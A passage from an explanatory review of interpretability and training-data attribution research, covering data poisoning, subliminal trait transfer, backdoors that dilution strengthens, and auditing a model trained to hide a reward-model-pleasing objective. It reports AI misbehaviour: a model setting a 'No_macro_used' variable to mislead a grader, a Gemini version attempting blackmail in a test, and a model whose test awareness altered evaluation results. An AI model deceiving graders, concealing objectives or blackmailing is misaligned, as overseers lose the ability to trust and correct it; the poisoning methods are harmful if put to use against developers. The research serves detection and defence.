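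These results show the effect of a large body of text, since 1% of 550 billion tokens is 5.5 billion. The researchers trained each model only once, and choosing an answer on a test is different from acting. It also remains unclear why, after post-training, the model trained on extra text about misaligned AI behaved better than the ordinary model.

### Traits hidden in unrelated text

A reader can recognise insecure code or a story about a hostile AI, but in other experiments the text that changed the model had no visible connection to the change. These experiments use distillation, in which a "student" model trains on text that a "teacher" model wrote.

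In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a teacher model to love owls and had it write nothing but sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers became much more likely to prefer owls. Misalignment could spread in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Language models prompted to find the hidden traits in the data couldn't do so reliably.

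The researchers also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose the teacher and the student start from the same weights, and learning to love owls moves the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. On any prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is a table of how much each part of the output changes with each weight. If the student takes one small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

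$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step moves the student partly in the same direction as the teacher's change, unless the two outputs were already equal, and never moves it in the opposite direction. The prompt doesn't have to be about owls for this to hold.

For example, suppose a model's preference for owls depends on weight A, while the numbers it writes depend on both A and B. Training the teacher to prefer owls raised its A, which slightly changed the numbers it writes. A student that learns to match those numbers will adjust both weights, and raising A strengthens its preference for owls. In a model that started with different weights, A might control something else, and copying the numbers would not strengthen a preference for owls.

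This fits the original experiments, in which traits usually passed only between models with the same starting weights. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, but Anthropic thinks the two models probably came from the same checkpoint. However, the theorem covers only one small step, and a real fine-tuning run takes many.

In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues traced the effect to "divergence tokens", the places where teachers with different preferences would choose different words or numbers. These made up about 5% to 18% of the tokens and were usually enough to pass on the preference. But the effect is fragile, and rewording the prompts or mixing data from several teachers mostly suppressed it.

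### When filters and paraphrasing fail

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect related to subliminal learning that poses a wider threat, because it doesn't require the teacher and student models to share a starting point and isn't confined to strings of numbers. The teacher was told to favour a target, such as Ronald Reagan, Catholicism or the United Kingdom, while giving brief answers to ordinary instructions. The researchers then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the target. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise. Students from several model families still learned to favour the target, although the strength varied. Clean versions of the data had almost no such effect.

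They tried eleven defences that act on the data, including some that no real defender could use. In one, a language model that knew the attack's target and method read the dataset and removed what looked suspicious. It flagged less than 6% of the poisoned answers, although the same approach caught every poisoned example in several more conventional attacks. In another, a model rewrote every answer.

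None of the defences worked consistently, but some helped. When the researchers deleted a random tenth of the Reagan data, GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 80% of its answers to questions about its favourites. The informed filter reduced this to 64% and paraphrasing to 60%. For the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, paraphrasing reduced it from 78% to 24%. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which is fair for most of their results but not for the drop to 24%. A classifier trained on real poisoned examples also eliminated the effect for one of four targets.

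Questioning the finished model directly worked better than searching the data. It raised suspicion in every test of the basic attack, compared with 30% of tests of an unpoisoned model. It was much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

The mechanism is uncertain. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations from their pretraining text, so a slight tendency in wording can point towards the same target in different models. This would explain why the effect crosses model families and often survives paraphrasing. But when they steered a teacher's activations towards the target, its answers mentioned the target openly but usually affected the students less. They found this confusing, and the proposed mechanism doesn't explain it.

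Simple statistics can explain why a filter misses something that training picks up. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each answer pushes the student towards Reagan by 0.1 on average, while ordinary differences between answers have a standard deviation of 1. A single answer is then almost no evidence of the push. But the average of 10,000 answers varies by only about $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$, so the push is ten times as large as the noise. Training adds up the pushes from the whole dataset, whereas a filter must classify each answer separately.

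In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested a method called GradDiff on the poisoned and clean datasets from *Phantom Transfer*. GradDiff compares the gradients that the two datasets produce. They report that it can identify the planted trait without advance knowledge of what it is. Most investigators would have a harder task because they would have no clean dataset to compare with the suspect one.

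### What the rest of the data does

These findings can be reconciled by a simple, mostly correct rule that common content is replaceable but rare or consistent signals are not. However, "replaceable" can refer to a single document or to everything that carries the same signal. Removing any one of the 250 poisoned documents would presumably leave the trigger intact, but removing all of them would not.

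Dai and Gifford removed one item at a time, while the poisoning studies added a whole group, so both results can be true. If an attacker's documents counted as a single item, removing that item would have a large effect. The Shapley value would instead divide the effect equally among 250 interchangeable documents, giving each 0.4%.

Being rare doesn't guarantee that data will influence a model. Most texts that a model sees only once leave such a weak trace that even the strong membership tests of Hayes and colleagues can hardly detect that they were in the training data. A rare signal influences a model only if it is repeated enough for the model to learn it and little other data counteracts it.

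The second condition may explain another apparent conflict. The 250 documents worked regardless of their share of the data, but in *Phantom Transfer* the effect depended on the share of poisoned answers. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers had about as much effect as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Ordinary web pages don't contain the attacker's trigger, so training on them does little to make the model unlearn its response to it. The basic attack in *Phantom Transfer* had no trigger, and every clean answer was an example of how to respond without the preference, so doubling the clean answers would mean doubling the poisoned ones to keep the same effect. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, and the two studies also differ in the stage of training and the planted behaviour.

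Adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples of reward hacking, all with an instruction that its only goal was to pass the grading script. Under that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, similar to a model without this fine-tuning. When they instead fine-tuned on a mix of 20% such examples and 80% clean ones with an ordinary instruction, the rate under the grading instruction rose to 16%, while the rate under an ordinary instruction didn't change.

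They explain this with a small regression model, in which both the task and the trigger can predict the trait:

$$\text{trait} = w_{\text{task}}\, x_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{trigger}}\, x_{\text{trigger}}$$

As a made-up example, suppose a model predicts a trait by multiplying the strengths of the task and the trigger by learned weights and adding the results. The task has strength 3, the trigger has strength 1, and the trait equals 1 in every poisoned example. Many pairs of weights fit these examples, and training tends to prefer small ones. The smallest pair is 0.3 for the task and 0.1 for the trigger, so the trigger contributes only 0.1 when it appears with a different task. Adding clean examples, which have the same task but no trigger and a trait of 0, forces the task's weight to 0 and the trigger's to 1. The trigger then produces the whole trait on any task.

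Clarke and colleagues found that the same examples had little effect in one training set but created a backdoor in another. An auditor who approves each dataset separately could therefore miss a danger that appears only when the developer combines them. The experiments used small models and datasets built for the purpose, so it's unclear how often this happens in practice.

### What this means for filtering and attribution

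Filtering works best when the unwanted content is easy to recognise and the filter finds nearly all of it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed medical content from the pretraining data of models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Removing individual tokens made the largest models as bad at predicting medical text as ones trained with about 7,000 times less computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about 30 times less computation. But medicine is easy to recognise by its distinctive vocabulary, which a disposition such as dishonesty lacks.

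Deletion can also fail when a developer knows which prompts are involved. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that had received only supervised fine-tuning. It sometimes got confused about the date and would attempt blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write new answers removed both behaviours, but deleting the prompts did not. New answers can push the model away from these behaviours, whereas after deletion the model still learns them from the original teacher's remaining answers. This fits Luo and colleagues' finding that rewriting examples works better than deleting them.

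In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, Koghuashvili (2026) trained student models on the answers of a teacher model that sometimes made excuses for breaking a rule. The students learned to make excuses too, even when their training data contained only dilemmas in which either choice was allowed, so no answer broke the rule. A developer who trains on another model's answers therefore needs to know about that model as well as the answers themselves.

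But traits don't always pass to the student. The AI company CTGT found that DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, was 45 percentage points more censored on questions sensitive in China than on matched questions. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) reports that American models that learned financial reasoning from its answers showed no increase in this censorship. The finding is reassuring for one trait and one kind of data, but nobody can yet reliably predict which traits will transfer.

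For attribution, the choice of unit, such as a single example or a group, matters as much as the method. Even if an influence function correctly estimates a near-zero effect for each of 10,000 answers, an investigator learns little about their combined effect. Testing groups that share an author, a source website or a teacher model is more promising. *GUDA* does this for image generators by briefly training the finished model to approximate one that never saw a given group. The results then depend on how the investigator chose the groups. For example, an investigator who grouped answers by topic could miss a trait spread thinly across the answers of one teacher.

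## What do investigations gain from combining internal readings with data checks?

When investigators don't know how to group the training data, a reading of the model's activations can suggest what kind of example to search for. If the search finds such examples, the reading is less likely to be an artifact of the tool that produced it. Anthropic's researchers used this approach to investigate the Russian replies from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6.

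### From Russian replies to faulty training pairs

The researchers began with a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. Its descriptions suggested that the model had come to see the distressed user as someone whose first language was really Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched these descriptions for names of languages in the five transcripts, where the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and found early signs of the language it would switch to. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so a general tendency of the autoencoder to mention foreign languages can't explain the pattern.

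The mentions often began before anything in the prompt could reasonably suggest a language, so the researchers suspected faulty fine-tuning data. For example, someone might have translated a Russian question into English but left the answer in Russian. A model trained on many such pairs would learn to detect faint traces of the user's "real" language, because those traces would help it predict the answer.

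The researchers later found pairs like this in the supervised fine-tuning data. A search for "vodka" or for Russian text would probably have returned mostly ordinary documents. With the descriptions alone, the developers would have had a theory but no specific data to fix. The pairs fit the behaviour closely, but proving that they caused it would require training the model without them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the descriptions to investigate why Opus 4.6 kept answering 48 to a problem even though its written calculations kept giving 24. They had suspected that the model had memorised mathematics problems with wrong answers.

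Internal readings can also expose bad training episodes that look harmless as text. In one episode, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway, and its script set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". The model wrote nothing about its reasons, but according to descriptions of its activations, the variable was a way to mislead a grader.

### A model trained to hide its objective

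Methods are hard to compare in real cases because nobody knows the right answer in advance. In 2025, Marks and colleagues therefore built a model with a hidden objective that they knew, and ran a blind auditing game in which teams had to discover it. The model, a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku, tries to do whatever it believes a reward model will score highly. A reward model scores answers during reinforcement learning.

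The first stage of training used synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. The biases ranged from harmless, such as favoring recipes with chocolate, to dangerous, such as disfavoring advice to see a doctor. The second stage used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

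*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) recounts that teams found the objective partly by looking at which features of a sparse autoencoder were active. But according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success in this game had until then depended crucially on access to the training data.

Even the features may have worked as a kind of data search. When Bricken and colleagues had AI agents play the game, the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model but failed with one whose training text left out the documents about the Oxford paper. This makes it hard to say how much of the earlier success came from reading the model itself.

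### Playing the game without the data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to separate the two by training a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder only on general text. Their auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the game. It could talk to the model and, depending on the condition, use either autoencoder or search the training data. To win, it had to do more than list the model's odd habits; it had to show the model knew that they exploited documented biases of reward models.

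Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, agents with the natural language autoencoder won 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, received one with chocolate, and found descriptions of this as a known reward model bias. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the model's habits.

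A single audit would therefore miss the objective more than five times out of six. Ten independent runs, each with a 12% success rate, would find it at least once 72% of the time, but someone would still have to pick out the correct report from the wrong ones. The autoencoder also had an advantage because it began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already held some knowledge of the Oxford documents. A developer would have the same advantage in a real audit, since it can copy its own model.

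Searching the data worked very well when agents looked in the right place. Agents limited to the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, and the natural language autoencoder gave them no further benefit. Agents with all of the training data did worse because they assumed the problem came from post-training and mostly searched there. The autoencoder raised their success rate. It didn't help agents find significantly more of the odd habits, so it mainly helped them explain habits they had already noticed.

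### Searching the data for a concept

A direction in the activations can also serve directly as a search query. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced one such query, the persona vector, in 2025. It needs only a description of a trait, such as "evil" or "sycophantic", as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. A program collects answers with and without the trait, and the difference between their average activations is the vector $v$. Developers can use it for monitoring and steering, or to screen a dataset before they fine-tune on it. For a prompt $x$ with training answer $y$, the screening score is

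$$\text{projection difference} = v \cdot \left[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\right]$$

where $y'$ is the answer the model would give already, and $a$ is the activation for each answer. The subtraction matters because training on an answer changes little if the model already answers that way. In a made-up example with $v = (1, 0)$, one training answer has the activation (3, 1) and the model's own answer has (2.8, 4), so the score is 0.2. Another has (2, 1) against (0.5, 1) and scores 1.5. A simpler method, the vector filter, skips the model's own answer and would rank the first example higher, 3 to 2.

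Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, connect these scores to influence functions. An ordinary influence function measures the effect of a training example $z$ on one particular answer, so it often picks out texts that merely share that answer's wording. Kowal and colleagues measure the effect on the concept instead:

$$\Delta (v \cdot a) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla_\theta \left(v \cdot a(x)\right)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z, \theta)$$

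A negative result means that removing $z$ would weaken the concept. If we ignore the curvature $H$ and assume that the weights affect the activations of both texts in the same way, the result depends only on how strongly $z$ pushes the activation along $v$. The projection difference roughly estimates this push.

These shortcuts save a lot of time. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with the full formula, 142 with the projection difference and 57 with the vector filter. Ordinary influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time to estimate the curvature, so the vector filter was about 20 times faster.

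To test the rankings, the researchers mixed harmless examples with an equal number of bad ones, such as dangerous medical advice, and retrained models after removing the highest-ranked examples. Filtering with Concept Influence reduced the bad trait more than filtering with ordinary influence functions. The shortcuts worked well when the bad examples resembled the test questions, but were much less reliable otherwise. On math problems with deliberate mistakes, the vector filter sometimes completely failed to find the examples that made the model "evil".

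The vector filter did best on real data, a set of conversations written by volunteers. A model trained on the 5% of conversations that the filter rated safest followed instructions as well as one trained on all of them. Its "evil" score was 0.8 out of 100, compared with 2.3 for the model trained on all the conversations, so the score was low even without filtering.

All these searches require someone to name the concept. A summary of *Concept Influence* describes a possible exception, in which features from a crosscoder (a relative of the sparse autoencoder) identified data that planted a backdoor, even though the trigger was not known in advance.

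### A fault that nobody planted

The open model OLMo 2 7B acquired a harmful behaviour during direct preference optimisation (DPO), a stage of its ordinary post-training. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers so that it favours the accepted one over the rejected one. When asked to spread false information about a competitor in no more than 50 words, the model refused before DPO but complied afterwards. Both versions refused when the request had no word limit.

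Goodfire traced this habit to the data in four steps:

1. Collect 150 harmful requests with formatting instructions that the model refused before DPO and answered afterwards.
2. Run both answers through the earlier model, subtract the activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer, and average the differences. This gives the probe.
3. For each training pair, subtract the activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted one.
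4. Rank the pairs by how closely their difference points in the same direction as the probe.

In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with an offensive or explicit request and the rejected one refused. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and rerunning DPO reduced harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs instead reduced them by 78% but slightly worsened mathematics performance. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, and removing everything from the four worst worked better than judging pairs one at a time, reducing harmful answers by 84%.

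Goodfire also tried a simple baseline: GPT-5-mini read each pair and rated how toxic its two answers were. This judge and a gradient-based method both did better than the probe when the researchers removed the fewest pairs, but the probe did better when they removed 30,000. The probe also cost about $30 to run, compared with $320 for the gradient-based method and $500 for the judge. However, it needs examples of the fault and a copy of the model from before the fault appeared.

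### Predicting faults before training

Someone who wants to prevent a fault has no examples of it yet. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) look for concepts that training on the data would reinforce, whether or not anyone suspects them. They run a sparse autoencoder on both answers in each preference pair, group features that tend to be active together, and check which groups are more active in the accepted answers. A model trained on these pairs will probably learn to express those concepts more often.

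The test used Llama 3.1 8B and Dolci, the preference data behind Ai2's Olmo 3. Predictions for the dataset as a whole closely matched the changes after training ($R^2 = 0.9$). Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate (0.58), partly because some kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so the predictions may be less accurate for unfamiliar prompts.

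The method found examples that reward compliance with harmful requests, and the trained model refused fewer harmful requests. It also refused fewer harmless ones, so not all of the change was bad. Other findings would have been hard to anticipate. Training made the model more flattering about users' physics theories and, according to Ai2 (2026), more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

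Knowing about a fault didn't always make it easy to prevent. Bhalla and colleagues' most reliable method for preserving refusals subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer expresses an unwanted concept:

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda\, s(x, y)$$

Here $s$ measures the concept and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers also used this approach to reward a concept, which strengthened refusal of harmful requests. But their best method produced a statistically reliable improvement in only one of four narrower faults, the habit of inventing web links on sensitive topics. The researchers think the other three, which include the flattery about physics, are too closely tied to behaviour the model learns from the rest of the data.

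Ai2 points out that this work required the individual accepted and rejected answers, the training recipe, and copies of the model saved between training stages. Few developers publish all of these.

### Tracing how a component formed

Attribution can also start from a part of the network. Chen and colleagues traced the origins of induction heads by applying the influence formula only to the weights of the chosen head. They replaced the answer's probability with a score for how well the head continues repeated patterns.

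The texts that mattered for one induction head also affected the others, so they seem to support the mechanism rather than a particular head. These texts were spread evenly through training, although the heads appeared quite suddenly. When the researchers blocked learning from 95% of the texts during the period when the heads normally form, the heads still developed to some extent. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023), an older study of image and text concepts, similarly found that learning a concept did not depend on any small set of examples.

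Chen and colleagues used their findings to design training data. They had a language model extract patterns from the 2,000 texts that most influenced a model with 14 million weights, then write programs that generate similar texts. Adding these texts raised the induction score of a model with 160 million weights by about 10%. Patterns taken from the larger model's own influential texts raised it by less than 3%.

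The models became better at using earlier text to predict later text when the induction heads formed sooner, and worse when the heads formed late. This is evidence that the heads contribute to the ability, although the added or removed texts could have affected it in other ways. The method also misses indirect effects, such as a text that helps an induction head by improving an earlier head it depends on.

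### How far planted flaws resemble natural ones

Methods that find planted flaws easily can fail on ordinary behaviour. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes a direct comparison. For the planted flaw, the researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, which made the model broadly misaligned. They then used several methods to choose 6,000 examples to remove:

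| Method of choosing | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence function | 12.2% |
| Changes in activations | 6.1% |
| Probe | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 0.0% |

The researchers then applied similar methods to habits that Olmo 3 7B picks up in normal fine-tuning, such as presenting both sides of an issue or telling users their feelings are valid. Removing the 10% of examples with the highest scores generally worked no better than removing a random 10%. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents combined "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet the model continued to produce such statements. Several of the habits also appeared in a model fine-tuned only on coding problems.

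The model had probably already learned these habits as part of an assistant character that almost any chat data brings out. If so, there are no particular fine-tuning examples to find. The experiment used only 1% of the usual fine-tuning data and adjusted the model in a limited way, so full training might give a different result.

Refusal was the exception, since removing the highest-scoring examples did reduce it. Goodfire's success with OLMo 2 also concerned refusal, so it may be weak evidence of how well probes would trace other natural faults.

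The way a flaw is planted can also affect how easily it is detected. Szablewski and colleagues gave small models three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military discussion. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each quirk appeared about equally often with every method. Interpretability tools still found the quirks much more easily with some methods than with others, though no method consistently produced the easiest quirks to detect. Quirks were often harder to find when they were put into the model's original preference training, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise, than when they were added afterwards.

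Quirks were even harder to find in models that had learned them from another model's answers. Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% in models trained on it directly. One possible reason is that the artificial text used to plant a quirk leaves its own traces in the activations, and a model that learns from another's ordinary answers doesn't acquire those traces. The models had only about a billion weights, so larger models with dangerous flaws could behave differently.

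The model in the auditing game was also unusual because it had been trained on documents that describe and name its flaw. An autoencoder could find the phrase "known reward model biases" partly because the model had learned to represent its habits in those terms. The model that answered in Russian had presumably never been trained on an explanation of its fault, and the researchers had to work out the cause from the descriptions' references to the user's supposed native language.

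## How much of a model's behaviour do these methods explain today?

Investigations such as the one into the Russian replies show that these methods can find the likely cause of a fault. They don't show how many faults the methods would miss, partly because researchers are more likely to publish their successes. To judge how much the methods explain, we need to assess three things separately. Coverage is the share of a model's behaviour that an explanation accounts for. Faithfulness is how closely the explanation matches the model's actual computation. Usefulness is whether the explanation helps someone do a job better than a simpler method would.

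A method can do well on one of these and badly on the others. A full list of a network's weights covers everything and is perfectly faithful, but nobody can understand the network by reading it. A probe can help catch a model cheating while explaining almost nothing about how it cheats. The Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small is fairly faithful, but it covers only one kind of sentence.

### Coverage depends on what one counts

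Existing figures for coverage measure different things, so nobody can combine them into a single share of behaviour explained. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Natural language autoencoders left 20% to 40% of the variation in activations unexplained.

The same measurement can look like a success or a failure, depending on the scale. Papers on sparse autoencoders usually report how much of the model's loss the autoencoder "recovers". Suppose, with made-up numbers, that wiping out a layer's activations raises the loss by 10, while replacing them with the autoencoder's reconstruction raises it by 0.6. The autoencoder then recovers 94% of the loss. But if training with ten times as much compute lowers the loss by only 0.3, an increase of 0.6 makes the model about as good as one trained with 1% of the compute.

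*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that a model with one of the best autoencoders of the time inserted at one layer usually predicted text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The estimate is old and depends on a scaling curve that is hard to establish for any given model, but the problem with the percentages remains.

Averages over ordinary text can also hide the cases that matter most. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that one of the field's original aims was to explain and anticipate problems that appear in unexpected situations. A tool could explain 98% of a model's behaviour on web pages and still fail whenever the model detects a chance to cheat.

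### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from AI research. Probes, sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so the explanations must come from the method or the input. For example, a random network still turns "awful" and "wonderful" into different vectors, so a probe can learn to tell the two words apart without the network having learned anything about them.

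A proper control runs the whole analysis again on randomised copies of the network. If $T$ is the score for the real network and $T_b$ is the score for copy $b$ out of $B$ copies, then

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

If none of the 20 copies scores as well as the real network, $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies this test to probes on BERT, an early language model from Google. The probes classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies at any layer, although the gap grew in the later layers. In identifying parts of speech, the probes beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers.

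A third test examined whether Pythia-160m, a small open model, represents where places are. Before any layer had processed them, the vectors for the tokens in place names accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Passing them through layers with random weights reduced this to about 38%, while the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. Training therefore added some information about location, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

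A layer that fails this test may still contain the information, because the test only measures whether training that layer added anything beyond what was already in the words. Other controls include shuffling the labels, which shows whether a probe is fitting noise, and testing partly trained copies, which can show when a result appeared. Many of these controls need no retraining and at most one extra run of the network, so researchers could use them on large models too.

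Passing such a test still doesn't show that the model uses the information. Interventions also need their own controls. For example, when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, they compared the effect with that of random steering.

### Several explanations can fit equally well

Comparisons with random networks can't expose every false explanation, because several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves this for a very small example. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two components, $A$ and $B$, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1.

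A researcher looks for the circuit by switching off everything outside each candidate. The network gives the right output every time if the researcher keeps only $A$, only $B$, or both, so all three circuits get a perfect score. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves $A$ and $B$ tied, and nothing about the network gives a reason to choose between them.

The researcher can tell the two circuits apart by setting $A$ to 0 while $X$ is 1. The real network still outputs 1 because of $B$. The circuit with both components correctly predicts this, but the circuit with only $A$ predicts 0. Repeating the original test on more inputs would never have revealed the difference. The backup heads in GPT-2 small cause the same problem on a larger scale.

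Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for conflicting explanations in networks small enough to check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many circuits reproduced its output perfectly. The researchers also found several consistent accounts of what the neurons in a single circuit represented.

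They then worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. For example, one can compute XOR as "either input, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both algorithms matched the network perfectly under intervention, each in several places, so someone who had tested only one would probably have stopped there.

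It's unclear how far this carries over to language models. XOR's four possible inputs rule out few explanations. A language model's much more varied inputs should rule out more, but the model also has vastly more components to combine into candidate circuits. Explanations can also take forms other than circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work from the 1990s that explained recurrent networks, an older design that reads its input in sequence, as machines that move between a set of states.

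Méloux and colleagues suggest that one could accept several explanations as long as each predicts the model's behaviour or helps people change it. That may be enough for repairing a known fault, but not for showing that a model has no hidden aim, because two explanations that give the same predictions in every test can give different predictions in an untested situation.

### A shared benchmark for circuits

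Researchers used to evaluate each new method with tests of their own choosing, which made methods hard to compare. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), introduced common tasks and scores. The tasks are the Mary-and-John sentences, addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark also fixes the pairs of prompts used for patching, because the difference between the two prompts largely determines what the task is.

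Each method must supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. For each circuit $C_k$, which keeps a share $k$ of the connections, the benchmark calculates a faithfulness $f$ with the same formula that Arora and colleagues used for neurons. It then combines the sizes into two scores:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

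CPR rewards circuits that perform the task well, while CMD penalises any difference from the full model. Suppose a circuit leaves out some heads that normally work against the right answer, and its faithfulness is 1.3. It does the task better than the full model, which raises CPR. CMD counts the extra 0.3 as an error because the full model includes those heads. CMD is therefore the better metric for explaining the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

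The best circuits came from methods that estimate each component's effect, for instance from gradients, and from methods that learn which components they can switch off. The benchmark also tests how well methods find the part of an activation that represents a given concept. A method that learns from labelled examples did best on this test, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than the raw entries of the activation vector.

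Mueller and colleagues see the clear differences between methods as evidence of real progress. They trained a model to contain a known circuit for the Mary-and-John task, so that they could check the methods' results against it. Such checks are rare because nobody knows the correct circuit for a model that learned the task by itself.

Later entries improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several circuit-finding methods helped, as did dropping components whose effects were unstable. Non-linear methods substantially improved concept-finding. These gains are harder to interpret because, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns, a sufficiently flexible method can match a network to an algorithm it doesn't implement. Such methods have even found algorithms in random networks. A leaderboard that doesn't also score random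 networks could reward this flexibility.

Researchers can test the faithfulness of influence estimates more directly, by retraining a small model without the relevant training examples and comparing the result with the prediction.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and then compared them with simpler tools. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report that simple probes did better than classifiers built from a few readable features, and that the autoencoders also did poorly at tasks such as unlearning. The team had expected the classifiers to cope better with unfamiliar data, because a probe can use every entry of the activation and so has more chances to pick up accidental patterns, but this was mostly wrong.

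The team thinks it lost time by measuring progress by how accurately autoencoders rebuilt activations with fewer features, without knowing how accurate they had to be for any practical purpose. It still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, which probes can't do. Data attribution similarly competes with word searches and with language models that read the training examples.

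In December 2025 the team announced that it had turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving specific safety problems. It now chooses tasks whose measurable results should indicate progress towards a larger goal.

Its main example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) summarises from the model's system card. The model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, but in more than 80% of them its output expressed suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the activations that might represent this suspicion. They found some of these directions by comparing a sentence that introduces a scenario as fictional with one that introduces it as real.

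When Anthropic steered the model away from these directions, it mentioned tests less often. With some directions, it also misbehaved in up to 8% or 9% of cases, though the rate was between 0% and 5% in most settings. Steering with random directions had neither effect. Anthropic thinks recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Even the highest rate of misbehaviour was no worse than the previous model's, which was about 11%. Still, a simple intervention changed what the test appeared to show, without requiring an explanation of the whole network.

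Nanda and colleagues concede that more ambitious work might succeed with enough time and investment. Cammarata is more optimistic and argues that researchers gave up on reading networks directly because they misunderstood the early evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network, were easy to interpret. Later improvements to the architecture raised the share to between 99% and 100%, with the same model size and training data.

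If this is right, the failures of sparse autoencoders count against one tool rather than against the goal of full understanding. But Goodfire's map of a model with more than a trillion weights covers what Cammarata's essay calls "a hand-picked slice", and the company has not begun a full audit at that scale. A readable neuron is also only part of an explanation. The stronger argument for continuing may be that people often find uses for a theory only after someone has worked it out.

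### Anthropic changes direction too

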